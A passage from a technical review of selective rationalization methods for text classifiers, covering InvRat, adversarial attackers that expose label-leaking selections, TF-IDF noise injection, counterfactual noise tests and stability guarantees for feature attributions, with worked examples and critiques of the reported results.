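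The paper measures accuracy and rejects overlap with human highlights as an objective measure. For example, a model might predict cancer from the name of a hospital in a radiology report. No doctor would highlight the name, but a rationale that includes it accurately shows what the model used and lets the reader see the problem. However, a selector that uses a code can also achieve high accuracy.

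The paper argues that copying a validated teacher makes it harder for a student to develop a code. This depends on the validation detecting any code the teacher uses, because a student that copies both the teacher's selections and its predictions will learn that code too.

REKD also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy over ten seeds, from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points for BERT Small, but the experiments didn't compare the selected words across seeds. All ten students were distilled from the same teacher run, so their rationales may well be similar. A retrained teacher could lead to different rationales.

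### Correlations that differ between environments

None of these predictors distinguishes words that are evidence for the label from words that only tend to appear with it. A complement predictor can make this problem worse. If praise for a beer's palate predicts its smell rating, the complement predictor can use that praise whenever the rationale leaves it out, so the selector has to include it.

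*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses differences between groups of texts, called environments. For beer reviews, the environments might be brands. Some brands smell better than others, but remarks about smell should have the same relation to the smell rating for every brand, while the relation between remarks about other aspects and that rating may vary.

Their method, InvRat, has two predictors that receive the same rationale. One of them also receives the environment. Each minimizes its own cross-entropy, L_i without the environment and L_e with it, while the selector minimizes:

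L_i + λ × max(L_i − L_e, 0) + penalties for length and scattered words

The first predictor uses only the rationale, and the second also uses the environment. If the second predicts the label better, the rationale's relation to the label varies across environments, and the loss penalizes the selector for the difference in performance. The selector is trained jointly with the first predictor and adversarially against the second. Only the selector and the first predictor are needed at test time, so new texts don't need an environment label.

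Chang and colleagues illustrate this with two environments. A remark about smell is positive in 50% of reviews in the first and 60% in the second. In both, the smell rating matches the remark 90% of the time, and the overall verdict in turn matches the rating 90% of the time. In the first environment, a positive remark and a positive verdict each give a 90% chance of a positive rating. In the second, a positive remark still gives 90%, but a positive verdict gives 92.6%, and a negative verdict gives only an 86.7% chance of a negative rating. Knowing the environment therefore helps predict the rating from the verdict but not from the remark.

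However, with the same number of reviews from each environment, knowing the environment would lower the loss on the verdict by only about 0.001. Training noise could easily hide such a small gap, so in practice the environments need to differ more. If a misleading correlation is equally strong in every environment, the gap is zero and InvRat can't detect the correlation.

In their first experiment, Chang and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of IMDB reviews. The mark indicated the correct label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews. Lei and colleagues' design selected the mark in 78.2% of test reviews and predicted 72.3% of the labels correctly. InvRat never selected it and predicted 87.1% of the labels correctly. Chang and colleagues left out the complement predictor because it would push the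 selector to include every mark.

The beer review training texts were deliberately chosen to have strongly correlated ratings, and were grouped into two environments by how well the other aspects predicted the target rating. The table gives token F1 in percent for rationales of 20 consecutive words, with validation accuracy in parentheses.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
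| Lei and colleagues' design | 12.3 (77.7) | 34.3 (78.9) | 21.6 (77.1) |
| With complement predictor | 14.5 (82.6) | 35.8 (83.0) | 22.6 (79.8) |
| InvRat | 53.5 (81.3) | 42.6 (81.9) | 48.0 (80.5) |

Because the ratings are strongly correlated, accuracy differs little even where the rationales differ greatly. InvRat's advantage isn't uniform. With ten words, its token F1 on aroma was 32.4%, practically the same as the complement predictor's 32.6%. People who saw only the rationales guessed the target aspect correctly most often with InvRat. Chang and colleagues measured overlap, accuracy and these guesses, but not stability.

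### Correlations that the selector creates

InvRat assumes that the misleading correlations are already in the data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues show that a selector can create such a correlation from clean data. A word or mark unrelated to the label can become correlated with it if the selector keeps it more often in one class, as with the dash in the beer review.

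Each of these six invented reviews contains one comma and one full stop, so neither mark is informative. The third column shows what an untrained selector might happen to keep.

| Review | Label | Kept at first | Kept later |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright gold , thick head . | positive | full stop | full stop |
| deep amber , lovely lace . | positive | full stop | full stop |
| clear , very pretty . | positive | comma | full stop |
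| murky , no head . | negative | comma | comma |
| dull , thin and gray . | negative | comma | comma |
| cloudy , ugly sediment . | negative | full stop | comma |

In the full reviews, a full stop goes with a positive label half the time. In the first rationales, it does so two times out of three, by chance. A predictor that learns this gives the matching label a probability of 0.67, and its average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64. The selector has access to the whole review, so it can then lower the loss to 0.41 by switching its choice in the third and sixth reviews. The selected punctuation now encodes the label perfectly, with a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one, so the predictor's loss can approach zero.

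Liu and colleagues' first experiment is less convincing than this argument. They trained a selector to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for choosing useful words, and then trained a predictor on its selections. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews for aroma. A predictor trained on full texts was only 58% accurate on the same fragments, perhaps because they contained little sentiment, but also perhaps because it had not been trained on fragments. The first predictor could have memorized the labels, since about 14 words may be enough to identify a training review. It did poorly on new reviews, which fits memorization better than a code, because a selector that followed a consistent pattern would follow it on new reviews too.

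To expose such codes, they add an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. For the reviews in the table, the attacker would keep the full stop in negative reviews and the comma in positive ones, and the predictor would be wrong every time. A predictor that relied on "lovely" would be harder to mislead, because no negative review contains that word.

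Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the attacker minimizes the predictor's cross-entropy against the wrong label. In the second, the ordinary selector and predictor minimize their usual loss, and the predictor also learns to give both labels a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's words. The attacker stays fixed during the second step and is not part of the finished system.

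Real reviews often mix praise and criticism, so the attacker may also find genuine evidence for the wrong label. Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor will still give a positive phrase at least a 0.75 probability of being positive, provided the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. By the same calculation, the method weakens a code but does not eliminate it. If the selector keeps the full stop in every positive review and the attacker keeps it in every negative one, the predictor's best output for a full stop is also 0.75, and its loss on the label is 0.29 instead of nearly zero. Evidence that occurs in only one class can still bring the loss close to zero, so training favours selecting that evidence over the code.

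On beer reviews, the attacker had a high success rate against Lei and colleagues' design, but only about 50% when the predictor was also trained on the attacker's selections. The high rate could partly reflect reviews that mix praise and criticism. The 50% rate is close to what the added training is designed to produce, since the predictor learns to favor neither class when given the attacker's words.

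Adding the attacker raised token F1 in all 24 main text comparisons, which covered beer and hotel reviews and started from either Lei and colleagues' design or FR. With about 10% of the words selected, F1 for Lei and colleagues' design rose from 48.8% to 57.8% on beer appearance and from 33.5% to 47.1% on hotel service. For FR on hotel location, the gain was only 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, arguing that chance was unlikely to explain gains across so many settings. The consistent gains support an average benefit, but with only one seed, it is unclear how much any one result would vary or whether another seed would select the same words.

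They also compared their method with Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, either prompted with two examples that included rationales or fine-tuned on labels alone. The table gives token F1 in percent, with FR and the attacker selecting about 10% of the words.

| Reviews | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
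| Beer, palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel, location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel, service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

FR with the attacker, a much smaller system than Llama, scored higher on three of the six aspects. Liu and colleagues didn't control how much text Llama selected, which affects the comparison. When they let FR with the attacker select about 20% of the words, its token F1 on appearance rose to 82.7%.

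Some of Llama's low scores also came from responses that did not follow the task. One published response supported a positive label for a beer's appearance with quoted praise of its taste and carbonation. Llama-3.1 is a small model from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current language models would select rationales.

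## Noise injection: what it changes in training and in testing

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) replaces some of the selected words with random ones before the predictor receives them. It does this only during training and adds no network, unlike methods that use complement predictors, full-text guides or attackers. The noise is meant to prevent degeneration, in which the selector might, for example, pass on the label by keeping a full stop. Replacing the full stop with a random word breaks that signal.

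### Which words the noise replaces

The noise should disturb unimportant words and spare the evidence, but the system trains without human highlights that could tell them apart. Storek and colleagues rely on TF-IDF, a weight for how distinctive a word is. It multiplies the word's frequency in the text by a factor that grows as fewer texts in the collection contain the word. "The" has a weight near zero, and "superb" has a high one. The procedure adapts a data-augmentation method that Xie and colleagues published in 2020:

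1. Before training, calculate a replacement probability for every word in every text.
2. Let the selector choose a rationale as usual.
3. For each selected word, draw at random whether to replace it.
4. Draw the replacements from the whole vocabulary, favoring words with low weights, so that "awful" rarely lands in a positive review.
5. Give the altered rationale to the predictor and train with the usual losses.

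For a text of l words, where word i has weight wᵢ and the highest weight in the text is w_max, the replacement probability is:

p × l × (w_max − wᵢ) / Σ (w_max − wⱼ), with the sum over all words j in the text

The sum covers the whole text, not just the rationale, so the average probability over the text is p. For the review "the film has a superb cast .", with invented weights and p = 0.2, the differences from the highest weight add up to 25, and p × l is 1.4.

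| | the | film | has | a | superb | cast | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Replacement probability | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The rationale "superb cast ." loses 0.39 words on average, while "the", "a" and the full stop together would lose 0.84.

Suppose the selector can keep only one token, and the predictor gives the positive label a probability of 0.9 when it receives "superb", for a loss of 0.105. Without noise, a perfect full-stop code would have a loss near zero, so training would favour the code. With noise, the predictor receives a meaningless word 28% of the time and can do no better than chance on those inputs. This raises the code's average loss to 0.28 × 0.69, or 0.19, which makes "superb" the better choice.

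A longer rationale weakens this protection. If the selector can keep three full stops, the noise replaces all of them only 2% of the time, and the loss of the code falls to 0.015. A fifth of an average IMDB review is about 46 words, which leaves plenty of room to repeat a signal. The noise also leaves every selected position filled, so it does not disrupt codes based on position or on the number of words. It rarely replaces distinctive words, so a selector could still signal the label with actors' names.

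### BERT-A2R with and without noise

Storek and colleagues built the method into BERT-A2R, a version of A2R that uses BERT in place of smaller networks. The selector keeps the 20% of words with the highest attention scores, or 20% of the sentences on datasets with sentence-level highlights. A separate BERT predicts from the masked text, so it doesn't use word vectors that already contain information from the rest of the text.

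They explain the benefit by describing training as a repeated game in which the selector gradually learns how the predictor responds, including its quirks, and noise makes those quirks unreliable. They offer this as motivation and don't prove it. In BERT-A2R, as in A2R, the selector's gradients come through the auxiliary predictor, which doesn't receive the noise. The noise can therefore influence the selector only indirectly, through the term that penalizes disagreement between the two predictors, and that term has a weight of 0.1.

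Storek and colleagues assembled a new benchmark, USR, because BeerAdvocate had withdrawn the beer reviews. It has 40,000 IMDB reviews for training, 10,000 for validation and the 2,000 highlighted movie reviews for testing. The test reviews come from an older newsgroup and vary more in length, so the benchmark also tests how models handle a mild change of source. The table shows results without and with noise, averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations in parentheses. "Fixed" means the selector's BERT weights don't change during training, and "trainable" means they do. They are trainable on the other datasets.

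| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 against highlights | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, fixed | 85.0 (0.8) → 85.8 (1.1) | 30.0 (0.5) → 30.5 (0.6) | −0.02 → −0.01 | 0.02 → 0.03 |
| USR, trainable | 82.4 (8.6) → 87.9 (1.8) | 27.6 (3.0) → 33.3 (0.8) | −0.03 → −0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| ERASER movies | 84.0 (2.9) → 85.7 (2.7) | 36.4 (2.8) → 38.6 (0.6) | −0.04 → −0.02 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
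| MultiRC | 66.1 (1.9) → 66.4 (0.8) | 19.3 (1.8) → 23.8 (1.4) | −0.02 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| FEVER | 82.1 (3.2) → 78.2 (1.9) | 36.7 (0.5) → 39.5 (2.5) | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.02 |

F1 rises in every row. Storek and colleagues report p < 0.01 for MultiRC and USR, p < 0.05 for FEVER and p < 0.1 for the ERASER movies. On those movies, the original A2R had reached an F1 of 34.9. Switching to BERT added 1.5 points, and the noise added 2.2. On FEVER, the rationales improved but prediction accuracy fell by almost four points.

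The USR scores look low partly because the human highlights are short. With noise, recall was 52.7% and precision was 24.4%, which implies that people highlighted less than half as many words as the selector kept. A selector that kept the same number of words and included every highlighted one would have an F1 of about 63%.

The gain is much larger with a trainable selector (5.7 points) than with a fixed one (0.5), which fits the idea that powerful selectors develop codes. But without noise, the trainable selector had lower accuracy and F1 than the fixed one. A working code should keep accuracy high, so at least some of those runs probably just trained badly. Random replacement is also an established way to make a classifier generalize better, whether or not a code exists. Planting a code, as the A2R experiments did, or trying to predict the label from the mask alone could separate these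 explanations, but Storek and colleagues did neither.

Almost all the sufficiency scores are negative, which means the predictor is slightly more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, as we might expect from a network trained only on rationales. With noise, sufficiency improved slightly for the trainable selector on USR and got slightly worse on ERASER movies and FEVER. These changes are at most 0.02, about the size of the variation between seeds, so there is no sign that noise made the rationales more or less sufficient.

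With noise injection, comprehensiveness never exceeds 0.05, so the predictor is nearly as confident without the rationale. The complement predictor reached a comprehensiveness of 0.35 on the ERASER movie reviews. Noise brings the selected words closer to those people highlight, but it leaves much usable evidence in the rest of the text.

### Does a smaller spread mean a more stable selection?

With a trainable selector, noise cut the standard deviation of F1 from 3.0 to 0.8 on USR and from 2.8 to 0.6 on ERASER movies, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.5 on FEVER. By an F test, which assumes normally distributed scores, a change as large as the one on USR would appear in about 3% of such comparisons if noise had no effect on the spread. The change on FEVER would be at least as rare. So noise can make the results either more or less uniform, depending on the dataset.

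The spread of 8.6 points in accuracy on USR may come from a single failed run. Four runs at about 86% and one at 67% would produce almost the same average and spread. Noise would then mainly prevent an occasional failure, and a typical run would gain only a point or two. Storek and colleagues don't report results for individual runs.

They also list as a limitation that noise sometimes makes training runs less predictable. This can be consistent with the smaller spread, because they keep the version with the lowest validation loss from each run, so training can fluctuate considerably and still end with similar test scores. Anyone who uses the method should still expect to train several times and compare the results.

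These results don't show whether the runs select the same words. Suppose two noise-trained runs both have the average USR precision and recall on some review. Each selects about 53% of the highlighted words, so they must share at least 5% of those, but the rest of their selections need not overlap. The two rationales could therefore have less than 3% of their words in common, while two random selections of this length would share 20% on average. The true overlap is probably much higher, but Storek and colleagues didn't measure it.

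### How much noise, and what it costs

The best noise level differed between datasets. F1 peaked at p = 0.05 on FEVER, 0.1 on the ERASER movies, 0.2 on USR and 0.3 on MultiRC, and too much noise lowered it on every dataset. The main results use these values except on the ERASER movies, where they use 0.2. The published curves show F1 on the test texts, so if Storek and colleagues chose the levels from these curves, the reported gains are somewhat overstated. Choosing a level this way also requires highlights, which a developer may not have.

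In a sample of 20 reviews, the noise-trained selector tended to keep longer passages, while the ordinary one picked out single words. The noise-trained selector also sometimes left out common words that belonged in the rationale. For example, it omitted "film" from a sentence saying that a film was perfectly cast except for one actor. Almost every movie review contains this word, so its TF-IDF weight is low, the noise replaces it often, and the system learns not to rely on it.

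The TF-IDF rule that harmlessly replaces "film" can also replace "not". When the noise turns "not bad" into a random word followed by "bad", the label stays positive, so the predictor learns that "bad" can indicate a positive label. Storek and colleagues suggest replacing TF-IDF with rules designed for the task, and a rule that protects negations would be an obvious start. They also expect problems in languages such as Czech, where one word has many forms, each of which would have its own weight.

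### Noise as a test of human highlights

Storek and colleagues assume that noise on unimportant words makes a model rely more on important ones. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had given a reason to expect this, using linear regression. Let x₁ be a feature that determines the outcome y, and let x₂ be a feature that only shares a common cause with x₁:

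x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

If z and the three u terms are independent with variance 1, regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If we can measure x₁ only with an error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because x₂ helps to estimate the true x₁. Adding noise of variance 1 to x₂ as well changes the weights to 0.625 and 0.125, so the model relies more on x₁, the right feature. If we could measure x₁ exactly, noise on x₂ would change nothing. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has a similar effect to measurement error, though they acknowledge that the analogy is speculative.

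Kaushik and colleagues then tested it on text. People had made the smallest edits that would reverse the sentiment of 1,700 IMDB reviews, and the researchers treated the edited words as the rationale. They replaced either those words or all the other words in the training reviews with random ones, trained classifiers on the result, and tested them on unaltered reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Yelp reviews cover businesses instead of films, and half are positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The SVM (support vector machine) is a much simpler classifier based on word counts. Longformer was trained on a different set of movie reviews, with ordinary highlights as the rationales.

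| Classifier | Test reviews | No noise | Rationale replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | IMDB | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM | Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT | IMDB | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT | Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Longformer | Movies | 97.5 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Longformer | Yelp | 88.6 | 62.2 | 84.7 |

On reviews like the training ones, losing the rationale did about as much damage as losing everything else. On Yelp reviews, losing the rationale did much more damage, even though the rationales contain far fewer words than the rest of the reviews. Without the rationale words, the SVM and BERT did little better than guessing. They must have learned from words that go with good or bad films but don't indicate whether a restaurant is good. Conclusions based only on texts like the training data are therefore somewhat doubtful. Metzner and colleagues found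 that pathology classifiers hardly needed the passages that specialists had highlighted, but they tested on reports from the same source.

The second prediction, that noise on the other words improves accuracy on unfamiliar texts, held for the SVM on Yelp at every noise level, but for BERT and Longformer only at moderate levels. BERT's accuracy on Yelp rose from 83.7% to 85.4% when 10% of the other words were random, then fell to 70.1% when all of them were. Longformer's accuracy peaked at 89.9% with half of them replaced. Storek and colleagues also got their best results with light noise.

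Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Accuracy on a second collection of pairs fell from 75.6% to 53.3% without the words highlighted as rationales, and to 70.8% without the other words. This comparison is less fair because they used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words.

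Noise injection has been proposed as a test of automatic explanations. If a method has found the words that truly determine the label, noise on those words should greatly reduce accuracy on unfamiliar texts, while noise on the rest should reduce it only slightly or even improve it. Gradient-based importance scores failed this test. BERT still reached 82.7% accuracy on Yelp when noise replaced every word the scores had picked out, but only 53.1% when it replaced the others. Attention weights showed no clear pattern.

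However, like any test that retrains the classifier, this one shows whether the chosen words are good evidence, not whether the original classifier used them. If the original classifier relies on "horror" as a sign of a bad film, a faithful explanation would pick out that word and should fail the test. The result also depends on how many words a method picks, since picking only a few leaves most of the evidence in the remaining words.

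### Guaranteeing that extra words keep the label

Noise can also provide a guarantee about a finished explanation. If a classifier labels "great cast" positive, we might want to know that restoring a few more words from the review won't change the label. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, define two versions of this property:

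- A rationale is incrementally stable with radius r if adding any r or fewer of the text's other words leaves its label unchanged.
- It is decrementally stable with radius r if the full text, with any r or fewer unselected words removed, gets the same label as the rationale.

"Robustness to added words" describes this property better than "stability" does, because the rationale stays fixed and the test is whether the label changes, not whether the same words are selected again. The property is also weaker than provable sufficiency, which requires the label to stay the same whatever the other words change into.

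Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. A 20-word text with a five-word rationale has 2^15, or 32,768, ways to add words to the rationale, and the number doubles with each further word in the text. Xue and colleagues therefore alter the classifier so that no single word can have much influence. The smoothed classifier keeps each word of its input with probability λ, drops the rest, runs the original classifier on what remains, and averages the outputs over many random draws.

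Suppose we add one word to the rationale. In any draw, the new word makes a difference only if it survives, which happens with probability λ. The original classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the average can change by at most λ. Adding r words changes it by at most rλ. In the worst case, the leading class loses rλ and the runner-up gains rλ, so the label can't change as long as:

r ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

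Here p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed classifier's two highest class probabilities for the rationale. With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and λ = 1/8, the bound is 3.2, so adding up to three words can't change the label. With λ = 1/4, the guarantee covers only one added word. Because p₁ − p₂ can't exceed 1, no guarantee is possible when λ is above 1/2.

Computing the exact average over independent draws would take 2^l runs of the classifier for a text of l words. The argument above holds even when words aren't dropped independently, so Xue and colleagues make the draws dependent. Each word has a fixed position on a circle with 64 points, and a random rotation determines which words fall within the section that is kept. Each word is still kept with probability λ, but there are only 64 different masks, so the exact average takes 64 runs.

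The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and the smoothing is severe for short rationales. With λ = 1/8, a five-word rationale loses all its words in 51% of independent draws. The smoothed classifier's label for it therefore depends largely on the label the original classifier gives an empty text. A classifier that predicts "no attack" by default could give a meaningless rationale a large margin.

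Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on texts and images with parts missing, which makes such inputs more familiar to the classifiers. Accuracy fell as λ decreased, but it fell less for RoBERTa on tweet sentiment and for an image transformer than for an older type of image network. SHAP tended to need the fewest words or image patches to reach a radius of 1 in both senses, and plain gradients tended to need the most, though Xue and colleagues don't consider the differences decisive. For the image transformer, a search for additions that would change the label often found none until the additions covered up to half the image, so the proven radii are very conservative.

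### Estimating how often extra words keep the label

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask instead how often the label survives. Their stability rate for radius r is the probability that the label stays the same when we choose at random among all the ways to add up to r words. We can estimate it for any classifier, without smoothing, by trying N random additions and counting. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that:

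N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, we need 2.996 / 0.02, or 150 additions. If 135 of them keep the label, the estimate is 0.90, and we can be 90% confident that the true rate is at least 0.80. Halving both ε and δ raises the requirement to 738 additions. The requirement doesn't depend on the length of the text, because we are estimating a single proportion.

Fewer runs are enough if every sampled addition keeps the label. In that case, ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε) samples show, with confidence 1 − δ, that at most a share ε of additions would change it. With ε = δ = 0.1, this takes 22 runs. Jin and colleagues present this as a certificate for the strict property that Xue and colleagues studied, but some additions could still change the label.

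A rationale can have a high stability rate even when adding one important word changes the label. Suppose a 145-word review has a 15-word rationale, and r = 3, so that up to three of the other 130 words can be added. There are 366,276 ways to do this, and almost 98% of them add exactly three words. If one of the 130 words is a "not" that always reverses the label, and no other word matters, it appears in only 2.3% of the additions. The label stays the same in the rest, so the stability rate is 0.977. A random sample of 22 additions would miss the "not" about 60% of the time. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may not be enough where the stakes are high.

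The text experiments used RoBERTa on six tweet-classification tasks, with 10,653 texts in total. Each explanation consisted of the top 25% of tokens according to LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients or a newer gradient method, with random selection as a baseline. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all methods had higher rates than random selection. On tweets, the methods' rates were hard to distinguish, so the rate may depend more on the text classifier than on the explanation. The older smoothing guarantee was competitive on tweets at small radii, but only with λ = 1/8.

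Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least one half, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. The stability rate rose more for RoBERTa than for the image transformer. They measured it with randomly selected tokens, so the improvement comes from the classifier rather than from better explanations.

Their theory suggests why this happens. We can write a classifier's score as a sum of contributions from single words, pairs of words and larger combinations. A combination of m words contributes only when all of them are kept, so smoothing multiplies its contribution by λ^m. Suppose the probability of a positive label is 0.5 for an empty text, "great" adds 0.4, and "not" together with "great" subtracts 0.8. The classifier then gives "great" 0.9 and "not great" 0.1. With λ = 1/4, the contribution of "great" shrinks to 0.1 and that of the pair to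 0.05, so the smoothed classifier gives "great" 0.60 and "not great" 0.55. Adding "not" no longer changes the label, but only because the smoothed classifier wrongly labels "not great" as positive.

Jin and colleagues prove that smoothing moves a lower bound on the stability rate closer to 1 by a factor of λ. The published proof counts only combinations of added words, which leaves out the pair "not" and "great" when "great" is in the rationale. Including such pairs weakens the original bound but preserves the factor. More seriously, the theorem assumes that smoothing doesn't change the distance to the decision boundary. In the example, smoothing reduces this distance for "great" from 0.4 to 0.1, which is also a factor of λ and would cancel the improvement.

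Both tests can also check the predictor of a select-then-predict system. The word-counting predictor from Zheng and colleagues' thought experiment would fail, because adding any word to "great" changes the count and therefore the label. A selector that decides the label first and then keeps three strongly positive or negative words would probably pass. Either "great" in "great cast, great script" would probably pass too, because no addition from that review makes it less positive.
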